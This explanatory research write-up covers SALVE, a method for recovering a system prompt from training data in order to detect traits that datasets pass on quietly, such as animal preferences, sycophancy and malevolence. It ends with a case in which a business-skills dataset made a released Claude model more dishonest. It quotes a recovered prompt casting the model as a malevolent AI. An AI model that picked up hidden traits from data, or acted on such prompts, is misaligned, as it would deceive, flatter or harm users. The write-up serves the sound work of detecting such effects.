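If a dataset changes a model in the way a system prompt would, it may be possible to work backwards and find the prompt. Hu and colleagues show why this should work for responses that a prompted teacher wrote. The expected loss of the untrained model under a candidate prompt s is

loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's responses + KL divergence from the teacher to the model with prompt s

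The entropy doesn't depend on s, and the KL divergence is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt. So no other prompt can fit the data better. The argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and trying every possible prompt is impossible, so Hu and colleagues search for a good approximation in three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and train only those vectors to fit the data, leaving the model unchanged.
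2. Ask the model to write out its system prompt in words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, measure how well every version fits 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

The method, called SALVE, recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. For the cat data, the prompt described an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love of cats. Seven standard methods for optimising prompts never produced a prompt that named the animal. The first two steps account for much of SALVE's success, since LARGO, an earlier method that also uses them, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

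The method was far less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by changing its internal states instead of prompting it. Only 22 of 108 runs selected a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the candidates included a prompt that named it, but a different one fitted the data better. A short text can't always express the effect of changing a model's internal states.

The test on selected data is the most relevant to a developer. Hu and colleagues applied SALVE to the pairs they had chosen by logit-linear selection, running it three times for each combination of trait and model. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt without being told the trait and predicted five ways training might change a model. For almost every model, Claude usually predicted the right trait from at least one of the three prompts. It almost never did so from prompts recovered from random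 pairs.

Some of the recovered prompts stated the trait directly, such as one instructing the model to imagine being a malevolent AI that exists to make others suffer. Others mixed the trait with invented details. A prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being very judgmental about carbohydrates. A developer who didn't already know the trait would have to decide which part reflected it.

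SALVE could also recover the animal from data that had hardly changed the model trained on it. Two Llama models showed very little subliminal learning under the usual LoRA recipe, but the recovered prompts still regularly named the trait. The same models acquired the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the layer that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that seems harmless under one training recipe might therefore still pass on a trait under another.

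Someone deliberately put a trait into each of these datasets, usually one that can be described in a sentence. A subset chosen for quality or difficulty may instead shift several behaviours slightly, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt may capture only the strongest effects.

### The Claude Opus 4.7 dataset

Ye and colleagues also describe a case involving a commercial model. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and it emerged after the model's release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues say the data looked like ordinary training data with no connection to honesty, and that the discovery led to better training for Claude Opus 4.8. They cite Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, which describes that model and its testing.

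Including a dataset is a selection decision in the broad sense, because leaving it out is the same as giving all of its examples zero weight. But Ye and colleagues don't suggest that a selector picked unusual examples from a larger pool, and they don't say how large the effect was or how Anthropic traced it to that dataset. The case is evidence that ordinary-looking data can have a side effect that a developer notices only after release, but it doesn't show that a different subset of the same business data would have prevented that side effect.
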